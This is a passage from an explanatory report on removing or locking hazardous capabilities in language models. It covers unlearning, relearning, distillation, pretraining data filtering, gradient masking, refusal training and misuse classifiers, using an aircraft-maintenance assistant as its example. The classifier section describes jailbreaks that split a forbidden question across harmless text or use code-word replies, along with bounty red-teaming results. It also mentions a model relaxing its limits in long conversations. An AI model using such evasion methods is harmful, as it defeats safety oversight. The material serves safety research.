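Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an experiment. One of their datasets pairs 20th-century events with their years. They made Llama 3 8B, an open model, unlearn the years, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing the year of one event helps very little in guessing the year of another, so if the model does well on the last fifth, those years must have remained in it after the unlearning.

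Deeb and Roger compared the unlearned model's score after retraining with the original model's score after the same retraining. If the original model got 70% and the unlearned one 63%, the recovery rate would be 90%. They tested RMU, gradient difference and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For knowledge from the model's original training, including a filtered version of WMDP, the recovery rate was at least 88%. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that the model's score on the retained material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the unlearned years.

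Unlearning worked better on made-up birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly beforehand. After gradient difference and training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above chance. Many unlearning benchmarks teach a model invented facts and then try to remove them, so they may overstate how well the methods work.

The experiment can show that knowledge is still there, but it cannot prove that knowledge is gone, since a model might hide each fact in a different way. It also needs a set of facts where learning some does not help the model guess the others. Deeb and Roger point out that a skill such as coding is hard to divide into independent parts, so the supplier could not use their test to find out whether its model had lost the ability to write exploits.

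### Relearning in 2025 and 2026

Relearning is the return of an unlearned capability after a small amount of further training. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the researchers recovered suppressed biology knowledge under every unlearning method they tested, and that further training was especially effective at recovering it.

Further training can also undo unlearning by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites evidence that training a model for a harmless, unrelated task can have this effect. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes a similar result for RMU, where a tiny amount of unrelated training restored most of the hazardous capabilities. The researchers who found this concluded that unlearning was not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training, which teaches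 a model to refuse.

Newer methods make models appear to forget more, and the effect lasts somewhat longer. In a test that used invented facts, the method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained quality, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. But both methods became less effective when the researchers retrained the models on the forgotten material.

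In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026), researchers used several methods to bring models to about the same WMDP score, 40%, and then measured how the scores rose. Models unlearned with the new method still recovered, though generally more slowly. The researchers claim only "increased resistance to recovery".

Recovery after training on virology is ambiguous evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, because a model that never knew any virology would also improve with that training. The researchers also recovered some of the lost performance with steering vectors, which is stronger evidence. A steering vector is a single pattern added to the activations and can hardly contain that much virology, so the knowledge was probably already in the model.

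### Distilling into a fresh model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used a better baseline, an "oracle" model with the same design as the unlearned model but never trained on the unwanted material. Any model can learn Korean from enough Korean text, so they asked whether a model that had unlearned Korean would relearn it faster than the oracle would learn it.

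Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities in both languages until the two models behaved almost identically. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. Yet when they trained it on Korean text again, it relearned the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A model that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The results were similar for arithmetic, where the unwanted skills were multiplication and division.

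This is strong evidence that a developer cannot confirm removal by testing outputs, however thorough the tests are. It also suggests a way to remove a capability, which Lee and colleagues call unlearn-and-distill:

1. Suppress the capability with an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Create a new network of the same design with random weights.
3. Train the new network to match the suppressed model's output probabilities on general text.

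The new network learns only the behavior that the suppressed model displays. Similarly, a programmer who rewrote Knight Capital's order router by watching it run would not have reproduced Power Peg, because the routine never ran.

Suppression has to be thorough before distillation starts, or the new network copies what is left of the capability. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted multiplication and division. MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set, left it with 80% and 1.3% respectively. Distillation also worked better after MaxEnt.

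Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model and then repairs it by distillation. Each weight becomes

new weight = (1 − m) × old weight + m × s × random number

where m sets how much of the old weight to replace and s sets the size of the noise. With m = 0.6, s = 0.1 and a random number of 0.3, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 + 0.018 = 0.218. A larger m makes relearning slower but requires more computation to repair the model. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

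The results for realistic hazards were less clear. On WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. That is plausible, but this experiment doesn't show whether the method would work on a frontier model. Korean and English are also much easier to separate than exploit-writing and ordinary programming.

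#### Removable experts

Another approach is closer to deleting code. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), researchers worked with models divided into experts, blocks that each process only some of the tokens. They added new experts, tried to move the hazardous knowledge into them, and then deleted those experts.

Moving existing knowledge into the added experts is the hard part. When the researchers only directed new training on hazardous text into those experts, the model still scored 68.4% on the target knowledge after the deletion, because the original experts still contained it. The full method also trains the model to send hazardous text to the new experts, and much less of the knowledge remained after the deletion. The researchers still applied RMU afterwards to reduce what remained, but the combination removed more than RMU did alone.

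Developers would not need to move the knowledge if they had put it in separate weights from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model trained this way resisted attempts to recover the knowledge, unlike models that underwent unlearning after training.

### Damage to neighbouring skills

In the WMDP experiments, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's overall MMLU score by only one point, but the model did far worse on the virology and computer security sections. Li and colleagues had used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They had also collected biology and computing texts for this purpose, but using them tended to restore the knowledge that RMU was meant to remove. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the damage to the model's general abilities.

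*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) gives a simple example of how unlearning one fact can damage others. When researchers made a model unlearn that the capital of France is Paris, it also unlearned that the capital of Spain is Madrid, 84% as strongly. The training objective doesn't favor forgetting only the fact about France, because the model can also make "Paris" less likely by forgetting what "capital" means or that an answer should follow the word "is".

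Other experiments support this. In *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), unlearning did the most damage to retained items whose activations were closest to the forget set. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image classifiers and compares them with models retrained without the unwanted images. Retraining would have preserved some of the nearby examples that unlearning harmed, so at least part of the damage comes from the unlearning methods rather than from removal itself.

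The damage also depends on how the model happened to store its knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) trained a series of models in which the unwanted knowledge overlapped with other knowledge to different degrees. For the same amount of forgetting, one method did about four times as much damage to adjacent knowledge in the most entangled model as in the least entangled ones. RMU did much less damage than the other methods, and the study detected no clear effect of entanglement on that damage.

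The 2026 survey describes a subtler failure, in which a harmless question gets a worse answer because it contains a word from the forget set. If a forget set about dangerous chemicals mentioned butanone, for example, the maintenance assistant might become less reliable when a technician asked whether MEK, the same solvent, was an approved cleaner. An overall exam score would probably not reveal this.

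*PreUnlearn* (2026) proposes an audit that resembles the avionics analysis of deleted code. The audit separately measures the target knowledge, closely related knowledge and knowledge of distant subjects. This is more informative than a single average, but an auditor still has to choose what to measure.

### Objections to the idea itself

Better methods might reduce the relearning and the damage, but Bogen et al. and Barez et al. also raise problems that would remain even if unlearning worked exactly as intended.

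One difficulty is deciding what to remove. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school chemistry course, but that removing all of high school chemistry would be absurd. A defender of unlearning can reply that some hazards are much narrower. Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example of data that a developer could remove. The experts behind WMDP also drew a usable line, even if other experts would have drawn it elsewhere. This reply works better for specific facts than for the ability to write exploits, which overlaps with ordinary debugging.

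A model may also reconstruct what unlearning removed. Barez and colleagues suggest that it could work out security exploits from basic programming concepts. Bogen and colleagues describe an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse that could still draw a recognisable Mickey, apparently because its training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney parks. Unlearning may still help, because a model that has to work something out is slower and makes more mistakes than one that remembers it. But this benefit shrinks as models get better at reasoning, so the objection to unlearning is probably stronger now than when Barez and colleagues made it.

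Users can also supply the missing information in the prompt. One could reply that most of the capability then comes from the user, as when someone loads a chess program onto a processor. This reply is weaker for an agent that can search the web, since it may find the information itself.

Removing dangerous knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. Likewise, a maintenance assistant could not warn a technician against mixing two cleaning products if unlearning had removed the information that they react badly together. Li and colleagues suggest giving most users the unlearned model and approved specialists the full one. That helps security researchers, but a technician who needs the warning would presumably be using the unlearned model.

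Bogen and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not expect a model that can do "everything but X". They compare such a model to the old idea of a computer that runs every program except the harmful ones. They think unlearning can be useful alongside other measures, and that a regulator might reasonably ask for best efforts instead of perfect results. DO-178C, however, does not accept best efforts at deleting extraneous code.

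### Unlearning against the four tests

The table scores two kinds of unlearning against the four tests for a counterpart to removing code.

| Test | Gradient difference or RMU | Unlearning followed by distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the part | Partly, through examples | Partly, through examples |
| Remove or lock it | Fails. Most of the knowledge is recoverable | Close to removal for separable skills in small models, unproven for frontier models |
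| Show that the rest still works | Possible for listed requirements, but damage concentrates near the target | The same, and the whole new network needs testing |
| Keep it from coming back | Fails. Even harmless training can restore it | Much better, but new versions need the process again |

Ordinary unlearning is also an unreliable way to disable a capability, because the relearning results suggest that the ability could return by accident. A reviewer can't check the change by inspection, either. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that the changes RMU makes to the weights are no easier to interpret than the weights themselves. Comparing the model before and after would show which weights had changed, but not which capabilities had been removed.

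Li and colleagues respond to the concern about relearning that if a company keeps its weights private, attackers cannot retrain the model, and the company can always unlearn as the last step before release. This answers much of the concern about misuse. It helps less with the maintenance assistant, because the supplier itself would keep training the model, perhaps on new manuals or workshop abbreviations, and would have to unlearn and test again after every update. Barez and colleagues add that repeated unlearning gradually degrades a model if each round builds on the last. The supplier could avoid this by returning to the original model each time, but would then have to redo all the later training.

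### A named hazard or an allowed list

Even if unlearning completely removed the assistant's ability to write exploits, it could still write Portuguese, suggest recipes and do many other things that no requirement calls for. An avionics reviewer instead starts from the requirements and questions everything that does not trace to one.

To do the same with a model, the supplier would need to keep what M-12 and M-13 require and remove the rest. It could write the retain set fairly easily, using questions about the manuals. Gradient ascent and RMU both need examples of what to remove, but the supplier could not write this forget set because it would have to include every ability that nobody had thought of.

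Pruning deletes parts of a network that a chosen task does not seem to need, so it requires only examples of what to keep. In *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), researchers used pruning to try to turn broad networks into smaller, narrow ones. They found that skills are often spread across many parts of a network, so pruning cannot precisely keep the wanted ones and remove the others. They had some success when they first trained the network to concentrate the wanted skill in fewer parts, and they tentatively concluded that pruning worked better for this purpose than distillation or training a small model from scratch.

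Deleting a named hazard leaves most of the surplus in place, but it targets the abilities most likely to hurt somebody. Keeping only an allowed list of abilities could also remove dangers that nobody has identified, though it might damage the general knowledge that lets the assistant understand a badly spelled question. For safety alone, removing the ability to write exploits would probably achieve more than removing a thousand harmless abilities. But a supplier that removed only that ability could not claim to meet the avionics rule, which makes no exception for harmless extras.

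## Training a model without the capability

Developers who follow DO-178C can avoid having to account for untraceable code by not writing it. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to leave out of its training data the text from which it would learn an unwanted ability. If this works, the model has no hidden ability to find in its weights or restore through later training.

The developer has to decide early what material to leave out, because a language model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, the long first stage of training. The supplier of the maintenance assistant normally buys a model after that stage, so it would have to choose one whose developer had left out the relevant material, or pay to have a new one trained.

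### Filtering documents

Pretraining collections contain hundreds of millions of documents, so a filter has to be cheap. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. Their full filter works like this:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and lists their key terms, such as "pathogen".
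2. A simple program searches every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two of them and go straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and estimates how likely each one is to be hazardous. The filter discards those above a threshold.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. A stricter filter skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms. O'Brien and colleagues used this filter for the main part of pretraining, where it removed 8.42% of the documents. For a shorter final phase with more specialist text, they compared the strict filter, which removed 9.36%, with the full filter, which includes the classifier and removed 4.96%.

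These filters throw away a lot of harmless text. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the hazardous-biology filter in this study can catch 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. The unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biosecurity questions correctly. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so WMDP scores can overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which they never show the model the four options together and instead measure the probability it assigns to each one. The filtered models scored at about the level of chance on this test. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects.

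The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject, using about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. A second experiment matters more for the maintenance supplier. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous material at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text. A supplier who keeps training the assistant on new manuals would have much less to worry about with a filtered model than with an unlearned one.

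Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this use of the prompt, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination of them worked once a model was trained further and then given the abstract with each question. The researchers also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private. These companies could give approved users a database of the missing knowledge and withhold it from everyone else.

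The researchers mixed deliberately false documents about biological threats into the training text, but this often backfired by raising the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

A filtering experiment at Anthropic had a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the margin above chance:

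(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The model's general knowledge, programming and prose did not get significantly worse. The small drop in its knowledge of the filtered subject is hard to interpret, because the unfiltered model knew little about the subject either. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and do not give the share of data they removed. They leave to future work whether further training or a suitable prompt would bring that knowledge back.

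The researchers compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate. But when they added it as a second stage to their chosen classifier, the resulting filter did not reduce hazardous knowledge, and even raised the score slightly. They think real web pages may differ too much from the artificial test documents. A developer therefore has to validate a filter by training a model on the filtered data and testing it, not just by measuring how well the filter sorts documents.

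An outside supplier would also need to know what the developer had removed. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, though OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its open-weight model. An avionics reviewer would want to see the filter, its threshold and the list of discarded documents.

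### Filtering single tokens

Harmless documents often contain a few sentences on an unwanted subject. Models can learn from even short passages: GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from English pages that occasionally quoted a French sentence. A filter that works on whole documents must either remove a useful page or leave the unwanted passage in.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove only the relevant passages from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, which is closely related. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not. In one version of the method, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but its predictions of them did not affect the weight updates. In a second version, the researchers also replaced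 each medical token with a blank marker.

The blank markers worked better. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had as high a loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents raised the loss only to that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Filtering tokens slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on less related subjects.

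Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. This is encouraging, but a model with 1.8 billion parameters is still tiny by the standards of 2026.

Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text the largest model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with blank markers. Larger models needed proportionally less training to catch up under every method, but RMU weakened fastest as models grew.

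After the same refusal training, the model trained with blank markers refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else, although a model that knows no medicine might be expected to be bad at recognising medical questions. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to distinguish familiar kinds of text from unfamiliar ones. Filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A maintenance assistant with the same weakness could decline every question about a filtered branch of chemistry, but it might not know which cleaning products a technician must never mix.

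### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Every filter misses some hazardous documents, and a large model may learn a good deal from a few of them. With gradient routing, the developer instead trains the model on the hazardous text, tries to confine what it learns from that text to weights chosen in advance, and deletes those weights after training.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) reports a test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The researchers picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and directed what the model learned from them into 80 units in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those units. Even after some retraining on virology, the model's loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on hazardous biology text and 0.032 higher on general text. Twenty tokens cannot cover all of virology, so related knowledge must have ended up in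 the same units.

*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a newer version called selective gradient masking. In ordinary training, each step changes every weight according to

θ ← θ − η·g

where θ is the weight, g is its gradient (how fast the loss rises as the weight increases) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Selective gradient masking divides the weights into a removable group and a permanent group, and changes the rule according to the label on the text:

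| Text | Removable weights | Permanent weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled hazardous | θ ← θ − η·g | No change |
| Labelled safe | Set to zero while the model reads, no change | θ ← θ − η·g |
| Unlabelled | θ ← θ − η·g | θ ← θ − η·g |
| After training | θ ← 0 | No change |

Suppose each group has one weight equal to 0.5, and η is 0.1. A hazardous passage gives the removable weight a gradient of −2 and the permanent one a gradient of 3. Ordinary training would change them to 0.7 and 0.2. With masking, they become 0.7 and 0.5. Switching off the removable weights during safe text trains the model to work without them.

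The experiments suggest that hazardous documents missed in labelling mostly don't change the permanent weights, although they can, as the row for unlabelled text shows. Once the removable weights have begun to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mainly changes those weights.

The researchers tested this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and then removing its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, where 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled, the model ended up knowing about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% as many. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. Larger models retained less from the unlabeled text, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

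A more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The researchers compared masking with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. Masking left the model knowing less biology than either filter did, and it preserved some of the medicine and chemistry knowledge that the strict filter lost. Masking also made training about 5% less efficient.

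The table shows how much biology text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
| --- | --- |
| RMU after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masking result comes partly from the model being slightly worse at everything. When the researchers compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general quality, the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages. The researchers measured only loss on text, because models this small cannot do tasks that would reveal a dangerous capability.

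Masking comes closer to deleting code than anything else researchers have tried on language models. The developer decides which weights should hold the unwanted knowledge and can later delete them, so one training run yields a version with the knowledge and a version without it. But the developer has to choose the subject before training starts, and nobody can inspect the remaining weights to confirm that they contain none of that knowledge.

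### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering and masking both assume that a capability comes from text about that capability. This is plausible for virology but more doubtful for hacking.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, at first only through its own apps and programming interface. It promised to make the model open-weight by 4 November by publishing the weights for anyone to download. During training, Moonshot had seen the model get steadily better at attacking software. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. Moonshot removed both when training the released version and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

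Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
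| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The released model failed twice as often as the version trained on everything, so the removal had some effect. But the released model still scored about 48 points higher than K3, compared with 57 points higher for the full version.

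General skill may explain much of what remained. An exploit takes a long series of steps, and one mistake can ruin the attempt. If there are 20 steps, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% raises its success rate from about 36% (0.95²⁰) to about 82%. More reliable programming could therefore produce a jump of roughly this size without any training in hacking. But greater reliability should also have helped with long programming tasks, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on an internal test of such tasks rose only from about 56% to 61%.

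The model may also have had the security knowledge already. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining presumably stayed in its weights. More practice at long tasks could have taught the model to use that knowledge. In avionics terms, Moonshot stopped adding surplus code to a program that already contained some.

K3's weakness at writing exploits suggests that particular training data matters. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents the results of a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes. They used ExploitBench, which is built on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A model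 can evidently program well and still be fairly poor at hacking, at least for a while. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If K3 learned partly by imitating the answers of US models, and those models usually refuse to write exploits, it would have seen few examples of exploits.

A cleaner experiment would train the same large model twice from scratch, with and without text about security. Until somebody publishes one, the best way to predict whether filtering will remove a capability is probably to ask whether the model could work out the missing knowledge for itself. A model can't deduce which mutations researchers found in a particular virus, so it has to read about them. But it can work out how a program handles memory from rules taught in programming courses, and if it has access to a computer, it can try an attack and see at once whether it worked. Filtering should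 therefore be more effective against knowledge of biological weapons than against exploit-writing, and it should become less effective as models get better at reasoning and practise more.

Moonshot sells a model for programmers, so it had to keep the model's ability to program. The maintenance assistant doesn't need to program at all, so its supplier could leave all code out of the training data.

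### Models made narrow on purpose

That would be a step towards an allowed list of abilities. Stephen Casper, who co-led the *Deep Ignorance* study, argued in 2023 for this kind of model, which he called "safely scoped".

The most direct way to make a narrow model is to train it only on text about its task, but there is too little text about the maintenance assistant's task. Suppose the airline's manuals run to 50,000 pages of 600 tokens each, or 30 million tokens. The model of children's stories in *Beyond Data Filtering* trained on about 19 tokens for each parameter, a ratio that gives good results for the amount of computation used. At that ratio, the manuals would be enough to train a model with about 1.6 million parameters. The children's stories model was 40 times larger and only had to tell simple stories, so the smaller model would probably not understand a technician's question.

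A second difficulty is that even unlimited manuals might not be enough to teach a model to read them. *On the creation of narrow AI* used an artificial task to study skills that build on simpler ones. Networks sometimes failed to learn a narrow skill unless they trained on a broad range of examples, because the easier examples taught the simpler skills first, which made the harder one much faster to learn. Reading a torque table probably works the same way. A model has to know what a unit is, what "unless" means and how a row relates to its heading, and manuals are not written to teach those things.

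This result supports broad training, but it doesn't show that the finished product has to be broad. The developer could train a broad model and narrow it afterwards, for example by pruning, though pruning does not separate skills cleanly.

Distillation is another way to train a model without the capability. The supplier could have a frontier model answer a million questions about the manuals and train a small model to copy the answers. A new network that starts from random weights learns only what is in its training data, as the experiments with distillation after unlearning showed, and these answers would contain no exploits. But the network would also have to learn English from the same million answers. In practice the supplier would probably start from a small pretrained model, which can already use English but also has abilities the supplier doesn't need.

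#### What narrowness costs

In the Wikipedia filtering experiment, both filters slightly improved the model's predictions on general subjects such as history and geography, because the model used the same amount of computation on fewer subjects. However, removing biology made it worse at medicine and chemistry. A narrow model may therefore perform better by concentrating on its task, except where the task depends on a neighbouring subject that has been removed.

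Small dedicated models can outperform larger general-purpose ones on simple tasks. Rathi and Radford trained a pair of networks, with 122 million parameters in total, to label medical tokens. The pair scored 0.830 on a measure that penalizes both missed tokens and false alarms, while an existing general-purpose model with 395 million parameters scored 0.794. The design of the networks seems to have mattered more than the subject of their pretraining text. When the researchers made half of that text medical, the score rose only to 0.834, and it fell slightly on a separate test.

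None of these experiments narrows the training data nearly as far as the allowed list would. *Deep Ignorance* removed 8% of the documents. Training a model only on aircraft maintenance and a little plain English would mean removing almost all of them, and good results from removing 8% don't show what happens when 99% is removed.

#### The maintenance assistant

Requirement M-12 allows a design that is narrower than any of these. The steps, limits and paragraph number that a technician needs are already in the manual, so the model only has to choose a paragraph. If the manual has 40,000 paragraphs, the model can produce 40,001 scores, one for each paragraph and one for "not found". A few lines of ordinary code then display the paragraph with the highest score. Because the model outputs only scores, it could not write an exploit, whatever its weights contained. It would do poorly on questions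 whose answers are spread over several paragraphs, but a technician might reasonably prefer to read the manual's own words.

The model would still have to understand the question, and broad training helps with that. A technician may misspell "torque", use a nickname for a part, or ask about MEK when the manual lists butanone. No supplier can foresee every such case and put it into a training set, but text from much of the web includes most of them.

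The supplier can measure the difference. M-13 requires the model to interpret 98% of 2,000 recorded questions correctly. If the small model scores 99%, the supplier has little reason to accept a frontier model with surplus abilities. If it scores 94%, it misreads 120 of the questions, and some of those misreadings could put a wrong torque value on an aircraft. That seems a more immediate danger than a hangar tablet that could write exploits on request.

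An airline could also use both kinds of model, with the small one answering routine questions and passing difficult ones to a general model. The general model would then receive fewer questions, but all its abilities would still be part of the system.

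## Locking a capability in the deployed system

Suppose the small model misreads too many of the recorded questions, so the supplier builds the maintenance assistant on a frontier model after all. The supplier cannot reliably delete the model's ability to write exploits, and it is too late to train the model without that ability. But the supplier can still try to lock the ability, as avionics developers do with deactivated code, and show that the lock works.

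AI companies can lock a capability in several ways. They can train the model to refuse, have other models check its inputs and outputs, restrict the tools it can use, and relax these restrictions only for approved users.

### Refusal training

In refusal training, the developer gives a pretrained model examples of harmful requests with replies that decline them, and adjusts the weights to make such replies more likely. Often the model then writes several replies to each request, a person or another model grades them, and further training makes the better-graded replies more likely. The developer mixes in harmless requests so that the model does not learn to refuse everything on a sensitive subject. The model keeps its knowledge, and the only thing the training changes is when the model uses it.

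Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how well this works without other safeguards. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages, and it replied harmlessly to 94.67% of them. When the company added the system prompt from its consumer website, the figure rose to 99.53%. The model refused no harmless requests without the prompt and 0.34% of them with it.

The system prompt cut the failures from about one in 19 to about one in 200. The grading was strict, and many failures were replies that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Still, the difference shows how much refusal depends on the surrounding text. A supplier that writes its own system prompt can't assume either figure applies to its product. Anthropic's reviewers also found that in long conversations the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier.

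### Classifiers

A misuse classifier is a model that scores the traffic to and from the main model, and the system stops an exchange if the score passes a threshold. To train one, Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is forbidden and allowed in a particular subject. It uses the rules to generate example conversations and trains the classifier on those.

The first version had one classifier for prompts and another for replies. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled from ordinary users. They also added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

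Anthropic researchers later found jailbreaks, or prompting methods that get round a model's safeguards, that exploited this division of labour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could scatter a forbidden question through harmless text and have the model reassemble it, so that the prompt classifier missed it. An attacker could also have the model reply in code words that a classifier could not interpret without seeing the prompt. These attacks made the model less useful, and two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. The gap between those two scores suggests that a better attack might reduce performance less.

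The researchers' solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the main model is still writing. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run than the original pair, so they put a cheaper check in front of it. In the final system, this check is a probe, a simple formula that uses activations the main model has already computed:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations for one token, and training sets the w's and b. A higher z means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. The system averages z over recent tokens so that a single odd word does not stop a reply. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

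The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the reply would continue.

Anthropic tested each version by offering bounties to people who could break it, which meant finding a single technique that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many criteria as an unguarded model's answer. A technique that worked on more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

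| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary queries refused | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

In a month of running on real traffic without blocking anything, the final system would have refused one query in 2,000. That is a low refusal rate for this much protection, and nobody found a technique that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions.

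The evidence that the final system is the most robust is weaker than the table suggests. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the two classifiers in sequence, the attackers would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. The results also depend on who is attacking. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found techniques that worked universally against the two classifiers in sequence, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

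#### Classifiers for hacking

Hacking is a harder subject for a classifier than weapons because so much of it resembles ordinary programming. In July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5 should block. It has four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware. The classifiers should block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, but the classifiers should block it until Anthropic has better ways to identify them.
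- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems. The classifiers should allow many of these requests but still block a large fraction.
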